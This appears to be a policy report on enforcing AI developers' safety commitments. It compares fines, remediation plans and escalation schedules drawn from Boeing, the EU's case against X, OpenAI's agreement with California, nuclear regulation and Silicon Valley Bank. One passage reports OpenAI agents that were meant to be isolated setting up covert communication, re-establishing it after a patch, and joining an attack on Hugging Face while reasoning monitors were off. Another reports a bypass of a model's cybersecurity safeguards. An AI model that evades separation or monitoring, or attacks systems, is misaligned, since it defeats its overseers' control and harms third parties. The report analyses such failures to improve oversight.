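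Guerrero and Innes used data on industries in each state from 1989 to 2003, so their results describe whole industries, not the individual companies that used the laws. States that passed immunity laws may also have differed in other ways. Still, the harmful effect of immunity is what the model predicts when a correction reduces S to zero. An AI statute could follow the better example by protecting a developer's internal safety audits from use in court without waiving penalties for the failures they uncover. But this privilege would also hide evidence from people with a good claim against the developer.

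### Fines that other companies notice

The model covers one developer at a time, but a fine may also change what other developers expect. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines this effect at 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, and employees who lied could go to prison. Regulators therefore learned of violations even without an inspection. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills committed 423 violations, but regulators issued only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

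Shimshack and Ward estimated each mill's probability of violating its limits in a given month, allowing for differences between states, mills, seasons and years. In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two thirds across the state. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year, the estimated reduction was only about 27% and no longer statistically significant. Without the statistical adjustments, violation rates were 62% lower in years after a fine.

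Whether a mill was fined seemed to matter more than the size of the fine. A 10% larger fine was associated with a violation rate only about 1% lower. Regulators also took 44 formal actions that carried no fine, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative orders. Shimshack and Ward found no effect of these actions on later compliance, either at the mill concerned or at other mills.

This last result seriously weakens the case that cure notices alone will keep developers punctual, because a notice of noncompliance is close to what a developer would receive. However, the study measured whether mills committed fewer violations afterwards, not whether they fixed the one in the notice. California's privacy regulator found that most businesses corrected a violation once it wrote to them. Both results can be true, since a warning may lead a company to fix a particular failure but do little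 to prevent later ones, by that company or others.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Only eight of the 23 regulators issued the 24 fines, and there were so few formal warnings that the study could have missed a modest benefit from them. A state that issued a fine may have become stricter in other ways at the same time. Because fines follow violations, some of the fall may also have been a return to normal after an unusually bad period. Violations were also rare, with about 2% of mills breaking their limits in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction would bring this below 1%.

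The result may partly carry over to AI. The few frontier developers would all hear about the first fine under SB 53 within hours. But the paper mills faced numerical limits on the same two pollutants, while each AI developer has its own framework. If California fined a company for leaving risk tiers out of a system card, a competitor whose framework had no tiers might learn little from it. The mills' violations were also visible in their monthly reports, so the study is better evidence about late system cards, which are visible too, than about skipped tests, which may not be.

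### Leaving some penalty in place

The research supports leniency for developers that report their failures early, but it does not support letting all others correct failures without a penalty. An overseer could waive most of the penalty if a developer reported a failure before anyone else found it, reduce the penalty if the developer corrected the failure after a notice, and charge the full amount if it did neither. The penalty for failures corrected after a notice matters most, because if it were zero, developers would have no financial reason to report failures themselves or to comply on time.

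Suppose the penalty S is $500,000 and the chance p of being caught is 0.3. If a developer ran a test but left the result out of its system card, adding it would cost $50,000. Keeping quiet would cost $165,000 on average, so confessing is cheaper if the overseer forgives the penalty. If the developer never ran a $5 million test, keeping quiet would cost $1.65 million on average, while confessing and running the test would cost $5 million even with the penalty fully forgiven. Raising S to California's $1 million maximum would increase the average cost of keeping quiet to only $1.8 million.

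Raising p would be more effective for expensive hidden duties. If auditors with access to a developer's test records could find nine in ten skipped tests, a remaining penalty of $0.56 million, well within California's limit, would make the $5 million test worth running on time. At the paper mills, an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine, but regulators there already received monthly reports and inspected each mill about once a year, so another visit could add little to what they knew. No law in California or New York requires a yearly outside audit of AI developers, so a first visit there could reveal a great deal.

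## Remediation plans and how their completion is checked

If a developer ran its tests but published the system card late, the overseer can close the case once somebody has checked the card. But if the card was late because nobody had to confirm it was ready before launch, the next one may be late too. The overseer then needs a remediation plan, which deals with the cause of the failure as well as its result. Boeing, the social media platform X and OpenAI have all had to carry out such plans or conditions, with mixed success.

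### What goes into a plan

Suppose a developer released a model on 1 March before an outside laboratory had finished its biological risk test. The table uses invented details to show what a plan might contain.

| Part of the plan | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The launch checklist left out outside tests, so the product team did not know that one was unfinished | The company fixes the wrong thing |
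| Corrective steps | Finish the test; add outside tests to the checklist; make the release software refuse any model with an unfinished entry | Nobody can tell a completed plan from an abandoned one |
| Owner and date for each step | The head of product changes the software by 31 March; the head of evaluations finishes the test by 30 April | Each department waits for another |
| Interim measures | Strict filters on biological questions from 5 March | Users bear the risk while the company works |
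| Evidence of completion | Dated test records, and a log of the software refusing a trial model | The overseer has only the company's word |
| Outside check | A specialist approved by the overseer repeats part of the test by 15 May | The company marks its own work |
| Consequence | If the company misses a date, it suspends access to the model until it finishes the step | A missed date costs nothing |

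The cause is probably the hardest part of the plan to get right, because a company can choose a flattering one. The developer above could truthfully say that the laboratory was late. A plan based on that explanation might switch laboratories without changing the launch procedure. The overseer should keep asking why until the answer is something the company controls.

The steps also have to be specific enough for someone to check whether the company completed them. Anyone with access can test whether release software blocks untested models, but nobody can show that a company missed a promise to "strengthen its safety culture". In *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, Chapman (2026) argues that regulators should require measurable targets for whether a safety tool works. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* offers courts a framework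 for remedies in lawsuits over social media and AI chatbots, and Chapman reports that it draws on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies.

### Correcting the process as well as the document

A company can repair the damage from a failure without fixing its cause, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructed the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 4 July they crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it, which also wiped the board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate, and many of them later took part in the attack.

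The patch fixed the server but did not address why agents could reach each other or why nobody was watching them closely. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for the models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. These gaps are easier to see in hindsight, since the staff who noticed the messages in May did not understand them. A remediation plan would at least have required someone to write down a cause before the evaluations resumed.

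A corrected process takes longer to verify than a corrected document. If a developer used to publish one in three system cards late and has changed nothing, it still has a 44% chance of publishing the next two on time. Its chance of publishing eight in a row on time is only about 4%, but eight releases could take a year. For a quicker check, the overseer can ask the company to submit a dummy model with a missing test and see whether the process stops it. The overseer could then close the case on the late card within weeks and keep the one on the process open for a few more releases.

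### Boeing's 90-day plan

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing and that Boeing could not produce a record of its employees removing them. Fitting new bolts to one aircraft is easy, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know how a factory could deliver an aircraft with both the bolts and the record missing.

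The FAA barred Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production in January, then at the end of February gave the company 90 days to produce a plan, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). The agency wanted "a measurable, systemic shift in manufacturing quality control", Phelps reported in *FAA Gives Boeing 90 Days To Establish A Quality-Action Plan*. It also met with Boeing after 30 and 60 days to review progress, according to CBS News' *Boeing shows feds its plan to fix aircraft safety*. These meetings gave the agency a chance to object to a weak draft before the deadline.

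Boeing's leaders presented the plan at a three-hour meeting on 30 May 2024 (FAA, 2024). It tracked six measures, including the hours workers spent redoing faulty work on each aircraft. Michael Whitaker, who then led the FAA, did not go as far as saying he had confidence in the plan, Scripps News reported, but he said the public should have confidence in the FAA's monitoring. The agency had moved from auditing at a distance to putting inspectors on the factory floor, and its own staff certified each 737 MAX before delivery.

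The FAA kept its production limit of 38 aircraft a month after Boeing presented the plan. At first the limit had little effect, because Boeing was building far fewer aircraft. It mattered more as output recovered, and the FAA did not raise it to 42 until October 2025. In September 2026, slow wing production was delaying Boeing's effort to stabilize output at 47 a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

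The FAA returned other powers separately. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, then began letting the company issue some again in September 2025. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA restored the authority in July 2026 after an eight-month review. That November, Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

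Boeing therefore spent three months writing the plan and more than two years regaining the FAA's trust. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the plan, since Boeing also changed its chief executive and had inspectors watching its work. But the FAA controlled something Boeing wanted, and it gradually loosened that control as the company produced results. An AI overseer could similarly limit how many new customers a developer may give access to a model until the developer has finished its repairs.

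### Boeing's earlier promises

Boeing had already promised to reform in December 2015, when it settled several FAA cases by paying $12 million and agreeing to improve its compliance over five years. It would owe up to $24 million more if it fell short. In February 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of that because Boeing had missed some of its targets, but this was a very small sum for a company of Boeing's size.

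A month earlier, Boeing had made a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company keeps certain promises. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, prosecutors had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and to strengthen its program for preventing fraud over three years. Boeing tested its own program, met prosecutors at least every quarter and sent them yearly reports. The department did not require an independent monitor.

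The agreement's three-year term was due to end two days after the door plug blew out. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" an adequate compliance and ethics program. Boeing disagreed. The agreement allowed prosecutors to make this determination themselves, and no court ruled on it. Still, they reached it only after more than three years of meetings and reports, which is a bad sign for self-certification.

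The breach led to more agreements. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024 and accept an independent monitor, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid more money, improved its compliance further and hired a compliance consultant, and in November the judge dismissed the charge. Prosecutors may have had good reasons, such as the risk of losing at trial or of harming a major defence supplier. But a company that sees a broken plan lead to another plan has less reason to finish the first one. Governments that buy AI models from the developers they supervise may find it just as hard to carry out a serious threat. It would be better to write into the plan a smaller consequence that the overseer is willing to use, such as a suspension of new releases.

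### X and the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, prescribes a remediation plan in more detail than the FAA's order did. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces Article 75, which applies when the European Commission finds that a very large platform has broken one of the duties reserved for platforms of that size:

1. The Commission orders the platform to submit an action plan by a set date. The plan must include an independent audit and must name the auditors, their method, the timing and the follow-up.
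2. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, has a month to give its opinion.
3. The Commission has another month to decide whether the measures are sufficient, and sets a period for carrying them out.
4. The platform sends the Commission the audit report and regular updates.
5. If the plan never arrives, is too weak or is badly executed, the Commission can take further measures, including daily fines.

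The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million for three violations. X's blue checkmarks misled users about whose accounts it had verified, its public archive of advertisements did not work properly, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to submit an action plan for the archive and data access. Article 75, which requires an audit, did not cover the checkmarks because the duty not to deceive users also applies to smaller platforms.

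X met the first deadline, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*. It later changed the label on its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium" (The Star, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). A Commission spokesman confirmed that X had also paid the fine (TechCentral.ie, *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation*, 2026). X continued its appeal against the decision.

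The action plan took much longer. X had until 28 April 2026 to submit it, 144 days after the decision. *X sees delay to deadline for EU regulators’ opinion* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Board's deadline then moved to mid-June after discussions between X and the Commission. On 15 June the Board concluded that the proposed changes were partly adequate, but that the plan as a whole was insufficient because its audit measures were insufficient.

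The Commission accepted the plan anyway in mid-July. *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that the Commission had "clarified several points that X must consider" after the Board's opinion. X agreed to improve the archive's search features, screen researchers' applications faster, give them free data and stop forbidding eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. It has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes, and must then submit the audit and carry out all of its recommendations.

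That last requirement is strong, but the Board's objection is worrying because everyone else depends on the audit to learn whether the other measures worked. A duty to "consider" a point is also hard to breach. The Commission promised to monitor the issues the Board raised, so the audit may turn out better than the Board feared.

Writing and approving the plan took more than seven months, longer than the six months X has to make the repairs. Some repairs were simple enough to require before the plan was complete. For example, X could presumably have deleted the ban on automated collection from its terms within days. A similar schedule would work poorly for AI developers because they replace their models so quickly. An AI overseer could require the easy steps within 15 days and make only the difficult ones wait for its approval. If the overseer missed its own deadline, it could let the developer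 start work on the plan as submitted, while keeping the right to ask for more later.

Outsiders found it hard to follow any of this. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) says his organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked the Commission for the full decision in January, but the US House of Representatives published it before the Commission did. The Commission argued that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. This is a real concern, but researchers who use X's archive every week are well placed to see whether it has improved. Alaphilippe points out that the Commission had relied on evidence from such groups to prove its case.

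The repairs also depend on X's appeal. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US government applied in September to support X's bid to annul the decision. If X wins, the Commission may lose its basis for enforcing the plan. Both sides have reasons to continue with the plan in the meantime, but a developer with a good chance in court may well put off the expensive steps.

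### OpenAI's agreement with California

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is the closest example of a remediation plan involving a frontier developer. It contains the same kind of dated promises, though it is not strictly a remediation plan because no one had found a violation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a for-profit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in California, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

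| Condition | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A second director, besides the chair of the safety committee, serves only on the nonprofit's board | Within a year of the restructuring | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026 |
| The company reports publicly on progress towards its mission | At least once a year | The first report fell due around late October 2026 |
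| Board members and senior staff are available to meet the attorney general's office | Every six months for the nonprofit, every three for the company | The agreement does not require anyone to publish what they discuss |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Continuously | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice |
| The nonprofit gives notice before it consents to a change of control or certain other changes | 21 days before | This applies only if OpenAI plans such a change |

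Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published on the agreement's first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and two directors appointed in July joined both boards. The critics also suspected that Christiano's appointment was a response to bad publicity after the attack on Hugging Face.

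The timing is a weak complaint, because a condition with a one-year deadline does not require anyone to act sooner. The complaint about numbers is stronger, but it is mostly a criticism of the terms. If Bonta wanted a board that could outvote the company's directors, he needed to ask for more than two people. The terms were also loosely worded, requiring that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" serve only on the nonprofit's board. A strict reader might take this to mean removing an existing director from the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap more than adding someone new.

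The safety committee is harder to judge. Not For Private Gain found Kolter's testimony encouraging but noted that nobody has disclosed when or why the committee asked for the delays, so the requests may predate the agreement. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Without such staff, the committee might not know when to use its power to stop a release. The agreement entitles the nonprofit to the company's people and resources where it reasonably needs them.

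The agreement has some advantages over a safety framework. OpenAI cannot rewrite it alone, because ending it requires both sides' written consent, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes. But it sets no penalty for a missed condition, and OpenAI immediately got the restructuring it wanted. The FAA, by contrast, kept its limit on Boeing's production until it saw results. Not For Private Gain recorded in November 2025 that Bonta had promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, but by then he had given up his strongest leverage. He could, for example, have made part of his consent conditional on the second director's appointment.

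### Who could check an AI developer's repair

The people who check a repair need different access depending on what the developer repaired.

| Repair | What the checker needs | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing document | The published document and dated records of the work behind it | The overseer's own staff |
| An overdue test | The version of the model that customers use, the test settings, the full results and a way to repeat a sample | A government testing institute or specialist laboratory |
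| A missing safeguard | Permission to attack it without the company closing the account, and logs showing when it was switched on and for whom | Specialist testers |
| A faulty release process | Launch approvals, internal messages, interviews with staff and the next few releases | An auditor who stays for several months |

An auditor with less access, or with no clear standard to apply, will probably check the paperwork. This happened in the first round of yearly audits under the Digital Services Act. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all nineteen reports and found that the auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessments and linked each risk to a safeguard. Only X received any negative opinions on its handling of those risks. In four cases the auditors declined to give an opinion because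 the Commission was already investigating the platform, even though an independent opinion might have been most useful in those cases.

An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer has a document entitled "biological risk assessment" without checking whether the test was any good. The overseer can reduce this risk by specifying in the plan how the auditor should check the test. An instruction to "repeat a tenth of the test on the public version and report any difference in the score" is much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than one to "review the developer's testing".

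A checker's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who can end its contract. The Digital Services Act rules out auditors who have recently sold the platform other services on the same matters and forbids fees that depend on the result, but the platform still chooses its auditor. The companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors will apparently choose theirs too.

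California's agreement with OpenAI contains a better model, though it applies to corporate changes. When OpenAI gives notice of a major one, the attorney general can hire experts to review it, and OpenAI must reimburse the reasonable cost. The same arrangement would work for safety repairs. The state would choose the specialist, the developer would pay, and neither the developer nor its investors could dismiss the specialist for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. This would also help small enforcement offices, which cannot keep experts in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning on staff.

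Many specialists in AI testing rely on developers' goodwill for early access to models, so a tester that writes a harsh report may not be invited back. The plan should therefore give the checker a right to the access it needs for as long as the repair takes. The developer need not hand over the model's weights, since the checker can run tests on the developer's own computers under supervision.

A monitoring trustee can also track whether a company keeps its promises over time. The Commission accepted one in June 2025 as part of AliExpress's commitments, and the AI Office may have to decide whether to do the same when it accepts binding commitments under the AI Act. Chapman regards the online marketplace's trustee as a sign of a new model of oversight, borrowed from financial services. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to deal with the risks of illegal products.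 The fine is not evidence that the trustee failed, because the Commission had left that part of the case open when it accepted the commitments.

The checker should send its full report to the overseer and the developer at the same time, so that the developer cannot negotiate the findings first. The public needs less detail, and an overseer can publish each step of a plan, its date and whether the checker has confirmed it without revealing anything dangerous. The EU's Ombudswoman criticised the Commission for refusing even to assess whether it could release X's 2023 risk report, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. Some secrecy is easier to justify for AI, because a detailed account of a biological test could help someone build a weapon.

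## Escalating review when a failure is not corrected

If a developer misses the deadline in a notice or abandons its remediation plan, the overseer needs a stronger response. It can follow a schedule it published in advance or decide case by case. American nuclear regulators mostly follow a schedule. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors relied on their own judgment, and the bank failed in March 2023 with 31 of their findings still open. AI overseers have no schedule, and they lack most of the powers that are stronger than a letter but weaker than a lawsuit.

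### Persuasion first

The best-known theory of escalation is responsive regulation, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They wrote that American regulation was often ineffective even though it was more adversarial than regulation elsewhere. They used game theory and studies from several countries to argue for combining persuasion with sanctions.

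Regulators usually draw the theory as a pyramid. They start at the wide base, with conversation and advice. If a firm does not respond, they move up to warnings, then penalties, and finally, at the narrow top, something like the loss of a licence. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* summarises the model as one in which coercion is the last resort. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, explains that firms cooperate early because they know the regulator can escalate to "the tough stuff".

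The regulator should also de-escalate once a firm cooperates, as Valerie Braithwaite (2007) recommends in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*. She recommends escalating when the firm makes no "genuine effort". A developer that struggles with a difficult biological test and reports every setback would therefore stay near the lowest level of enforcement, while one that ignored the overseer's letters would quickly face stronger measures, even if its failure were easier to correct.

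John Braithwaite considers listening more fundamental than the pyramid of escalating responses. Listening first suits AI oversight because developers and their critics have mostly disagreed about what a promise meant. An overseer would have learned more by first asking OpenAI whether its missing risk tiers existed than by starting with a fine.

### Objections to the pyramid

Escalation depends more on repeated dealings between a regulator and a firm than on the number of firms. Frontier developers release models every few months, so an AI overseer would soon have a reputation with each of them. The small number of developers would still be a disadvantage. A nursing home regulator can try persuasion on hundreds of firms, see how often it works, and penalize the few that refuse as a warning to the rest. With only a handful of developers, an AI overseer would learn slowly, and every penalty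 would draw political attention. Escalation would also work less well on a developer that thinks its next model will matter far more than its later relations with the regulator.

The overseer also has to know about a failure before it can persuade anyone to correct it. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what theories like this one offer regulators that have trouble detecting violations or moving inspectors to where they are needed. These theories probably offer little help when a developer skips internal tests.

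The pyramid can also be too slow when a single failure could be catastrophic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio put off a shutdown during which it would be checked for cracked tubing. In March 2002, after the delay, the plant found that leaks had badly corroded the reactor vessel head, a vital barrier against radiation release. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In reply, NRC (2004) said a draft of the audit was unbalanced and rejected two of its recommendations, but accepted part of the criticism of its own oversight.

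Defenders of responsive regulation can reply that starting with mild measures is only a presumption, so a regulator can start with stronger ones when the danger is great. This is a good reply if the regulator decides in advance which failures qualify. Otherwise, it will usually have a defensible reason to wait a little longer.

A top sanction that nobody expects the regulator to use weakens every step below it. If the only severe step is to shut down a model that hospitals and ministries rely on, a developer may conclude that the shutdown will never happen. It can then ignore a warning, because the next step is only another warning. Prosecutors had this problem with Boeing, whose broken agreement led to further agreements. The best remedy is to add intermediate sanctions that the regulator would be able to use in practice, such as holding back the developer's next release. Making the top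 sanction harsher may not help. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, accepts that a tough top sanction does not always encourage cooperation, because violence at that level can be counterproductive.

### How the NRC moves a reactor between columns

The NRC has used fixed triggers since 2000. Its inspectors grade each problem by safety significance: Green (very low), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). The agency also assigns colours to performance figures that operators submit every quarter. It then uses the colours to place each reactor in one of the five columns of an "action matrix". The table simplifies the matrix in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

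| Column | What puts a reactor there | Extra inspection | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | None | The operator corrects its own problems |
| 2 | Any other White result | Inspectors review the operator's account of the cause and its corrections | A mid-level NRC manager meets the operator |
| 3 | One Yellow | A broader inspection, including whether the plant's safety culture contributed | A regional head meets senior managers |
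| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Inspectors examine how wide and deep the problems are | An outside assessment of safety culture, an improvement plan and a meeting with the commissioners |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Continues during the shutdown | The NRC orders a shutdown |

The move to Column 5 depends on judgment, though the manual gives examples of grounds for it, such as managers repeatedly failing to stop earlier problems from recurring. A reactor would normally pass through Column 4 first, but the NRC can skip that step.

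Leaving a column is harder than entering one. For a reactor in Column 4, the NRC writes a letter listing the operator's promised actions in terms "as clear and objective as possible". The reactor stays in that column until the NRC has checked those actions, even if the original findings are closed. A finding still counts while the operator appeals against its colour, so appealing gains no time.

The matrix has few strict time limits. The commissioners should meet the operator of a Column 4 reactor within six months, but they can take longer. Six months would be far too slow for AI, because OpenAI released two models and a preview between June and early September 2026.

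### Has the matrix worked?

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a critical group, reviewed the first decade. When results began to worsen at one of its plants, the Arizona Public Service Company blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies. The move to Column 2 brought more inspectors, who found several more such events. The reactors continued to decline, moving through Column 3 and into Column 4, and the company replaced the plant's senior management. Escalation therefore exposed problems that the company had denied, but the early steps did not persuade it to fix them.

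Some reactor operators also seemed able to tolerate closer inspection. Oconee Unit 1 in South Carolina spent 67.5% of quarters outside Column 1, and Cooper in Nebraska spent 65%. An AI developer may likewise put up with added scrutiny if its overseer never adds restrictions.

The NRC recently loosened its triggers. Under the old rules, three White results in one performance area moved a reactor to Column 3. The NRC staff proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) that White results no longer add up in this way, and that White findings identified by the operator not count at all. A 2024 law had required the review, and President Trump had just ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. The commissioners approved both changes in January, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

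The staff pointed out that no reactor had reached Column 3 since 2015 by accumulating White results. The old trigger may have been redundant, or operators with two White results may have worked hard to avoid a third, in which case removing the trigger could do some harm. The figures are consistent with both explanations. One commissioner, who voted for the change on self-identified findings, warned that the agency must understand the cumulative effect of its reforms, according to NRC records.

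The matrix also depends on inspectors having good access to the sites they oversee. Even after further revisions in 2026, the NRC expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). No AI regulator has staff working inside a developer's offices, so one that copied the matrix could have few inspection findings to apply it to.

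### Prompt corrective action in banking

American bank law uses a different trigger: since 1991, Congress has required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. The main steps come from section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and the rules under it. The table gives the best-known ratio for each category, though a bank can also enter the first two categories through other ratios.

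| Category | Trigger | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | Total capital below 8% of risk-weighted assets | The bank normally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator 60 days to decide on it. The bank faces limits on growth. |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Total capital below 6% of risk-weighted assets | The regulator must also take a stronger step, such as making the bank raise capital or replace managers. |
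| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | The regulator normally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or justify another course. |

These rules put deadlines on the regulator as well as the bank, which the NRC's matrix mostly does not. They also stop a weak bank from growing while it prepares its plan. An AI overseer could do the same by limiting a developer's new customers.

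The record of prompt corrective action is disappointing, however. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 failures of insured institutions since the financial crisis began in 2007, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. American Banker's *GAO: Regulators' Response System Needs to be Fixed* reported that failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action did not cost the fund much less than those that had not.

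GAO blamed the trigger because bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before capital falls, so a bank may be beyond saving by the time its capital drops below the threshold. The comparison shows that a precise trigger with firm deadlines can still take effect too late. It does not show that the rules are useless, since it leaves out banks that recovered or that raised capital early to stay above the threshold.

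For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to wait for incidents. A count of people harmed by a model is fairly objective, but it rises only after the safeguards have failed. Overdue tests and unanswered letters are better triggers for escalation because they come earlier.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Capital was not a useful warning sign at Silicon Valley Bank either. In August 2022, supervisors gave its capital the highest rating available. Seven months later, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next morning. The state closed the bank on 10 March 2023.

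Supervisors at the Federal Reserve had seen many of the problems. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review says that the 31 open findings were about triple the number at similar banks, and that supervisors "did not take sufficient steps" to get the problems fixed quickly enough. Escalation stalled at several points:

- In November 2021, supervisors issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. They questioned whether they could reasonably lower its rating, because they had rated it satisfactory that July.
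- From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests and switched to less conservative assumptions. Supervisors treated the shortfall as "operational", although it broke a regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action.
- In August 2022, they lowered the bank's ratings for the first time since at least 2017.
- They then spent more than seven months developing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix the problems. The bank failed before they delivered it.

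The Federal Reserve found that supervisors had also told the bank in 2021 to expect a memorandum about its information technology, but dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no formal policy required this.

Labeling a finding urgent can mean little without a deadline. When the bank failed, 15 of its 31 open findings had been open for more than a year. Five of those were "matters requiring immediate attention", and one dated from June 2020.

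If supervisors had been required to issue a formal order whenever a matter requiring immediate attention stayed open for a year, they would have had to issue one in June 2021 over the way the bank fixed vulnerabilities. That was 21 months before the bank failed. The liquidity findings would have triggered another order in November 2022. That order would still have come before the memorandum, though four months might not have been enough to save the bank.

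The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review warns that staff wrote it with hindsight and in under seven weeks. Investigators also disagree about what caused the delays. The Fed's inspector general conducted a separate inquiry, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which section 38 requires after a costly failure. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this inquiry was more critical of the supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture at the top. But according to the Federal Reserve, an earlier review of bank supervision had already identified delay from "a consensus-driven culture", so the problem was probably not limited to one bank or one set of officials.

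### Fixed triggers with recorded exceptions

Fixed triggers would help an AI overseer most by reducing hesitation. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a plausible reason for each delay, and nobody had to justify the overall delay. A trigger makes escalation the default, so officials have to explain why they are not acting. It also makes the threat of escalation more believable to developers.

But a developer can satisfy a crude trigger without correcting anything, for example by sending a thin report on the last day. A fixed rule will also miss some dangers that nobody anticipated. The NRC allows exceptions to its matrix for such cases. Its senior staff official must approve each one, and the agency publishes the reasons. The NRC lists 23 exceptions since 2000. In 2015, it used one to place the Monticello plant in Column 2 when the matrix called for Column 4. Under the current manual, exceptions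 should change only the agency's response, not the column, so the public can still see how serious the findings were.

An AI overseer could adopt the same arrangement, but it should be able to escalate faster than the schedule on its own judgment, because some failures will be urgent. It should need a senior official's signature and a published reason to escalate more slowly. If a developer changes its test method after a bad result, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its stress tests, the overseer should treat that as grounds to move up a step until an independent reviewer has checked the new method.

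### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

The American government has already used a step near the top of the pyramid. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company said it had to disable both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

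The stated reason was national security, and there is no sign that Anthropic had missed a safety commitment. Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 became widely available again from 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations that the government had approved.

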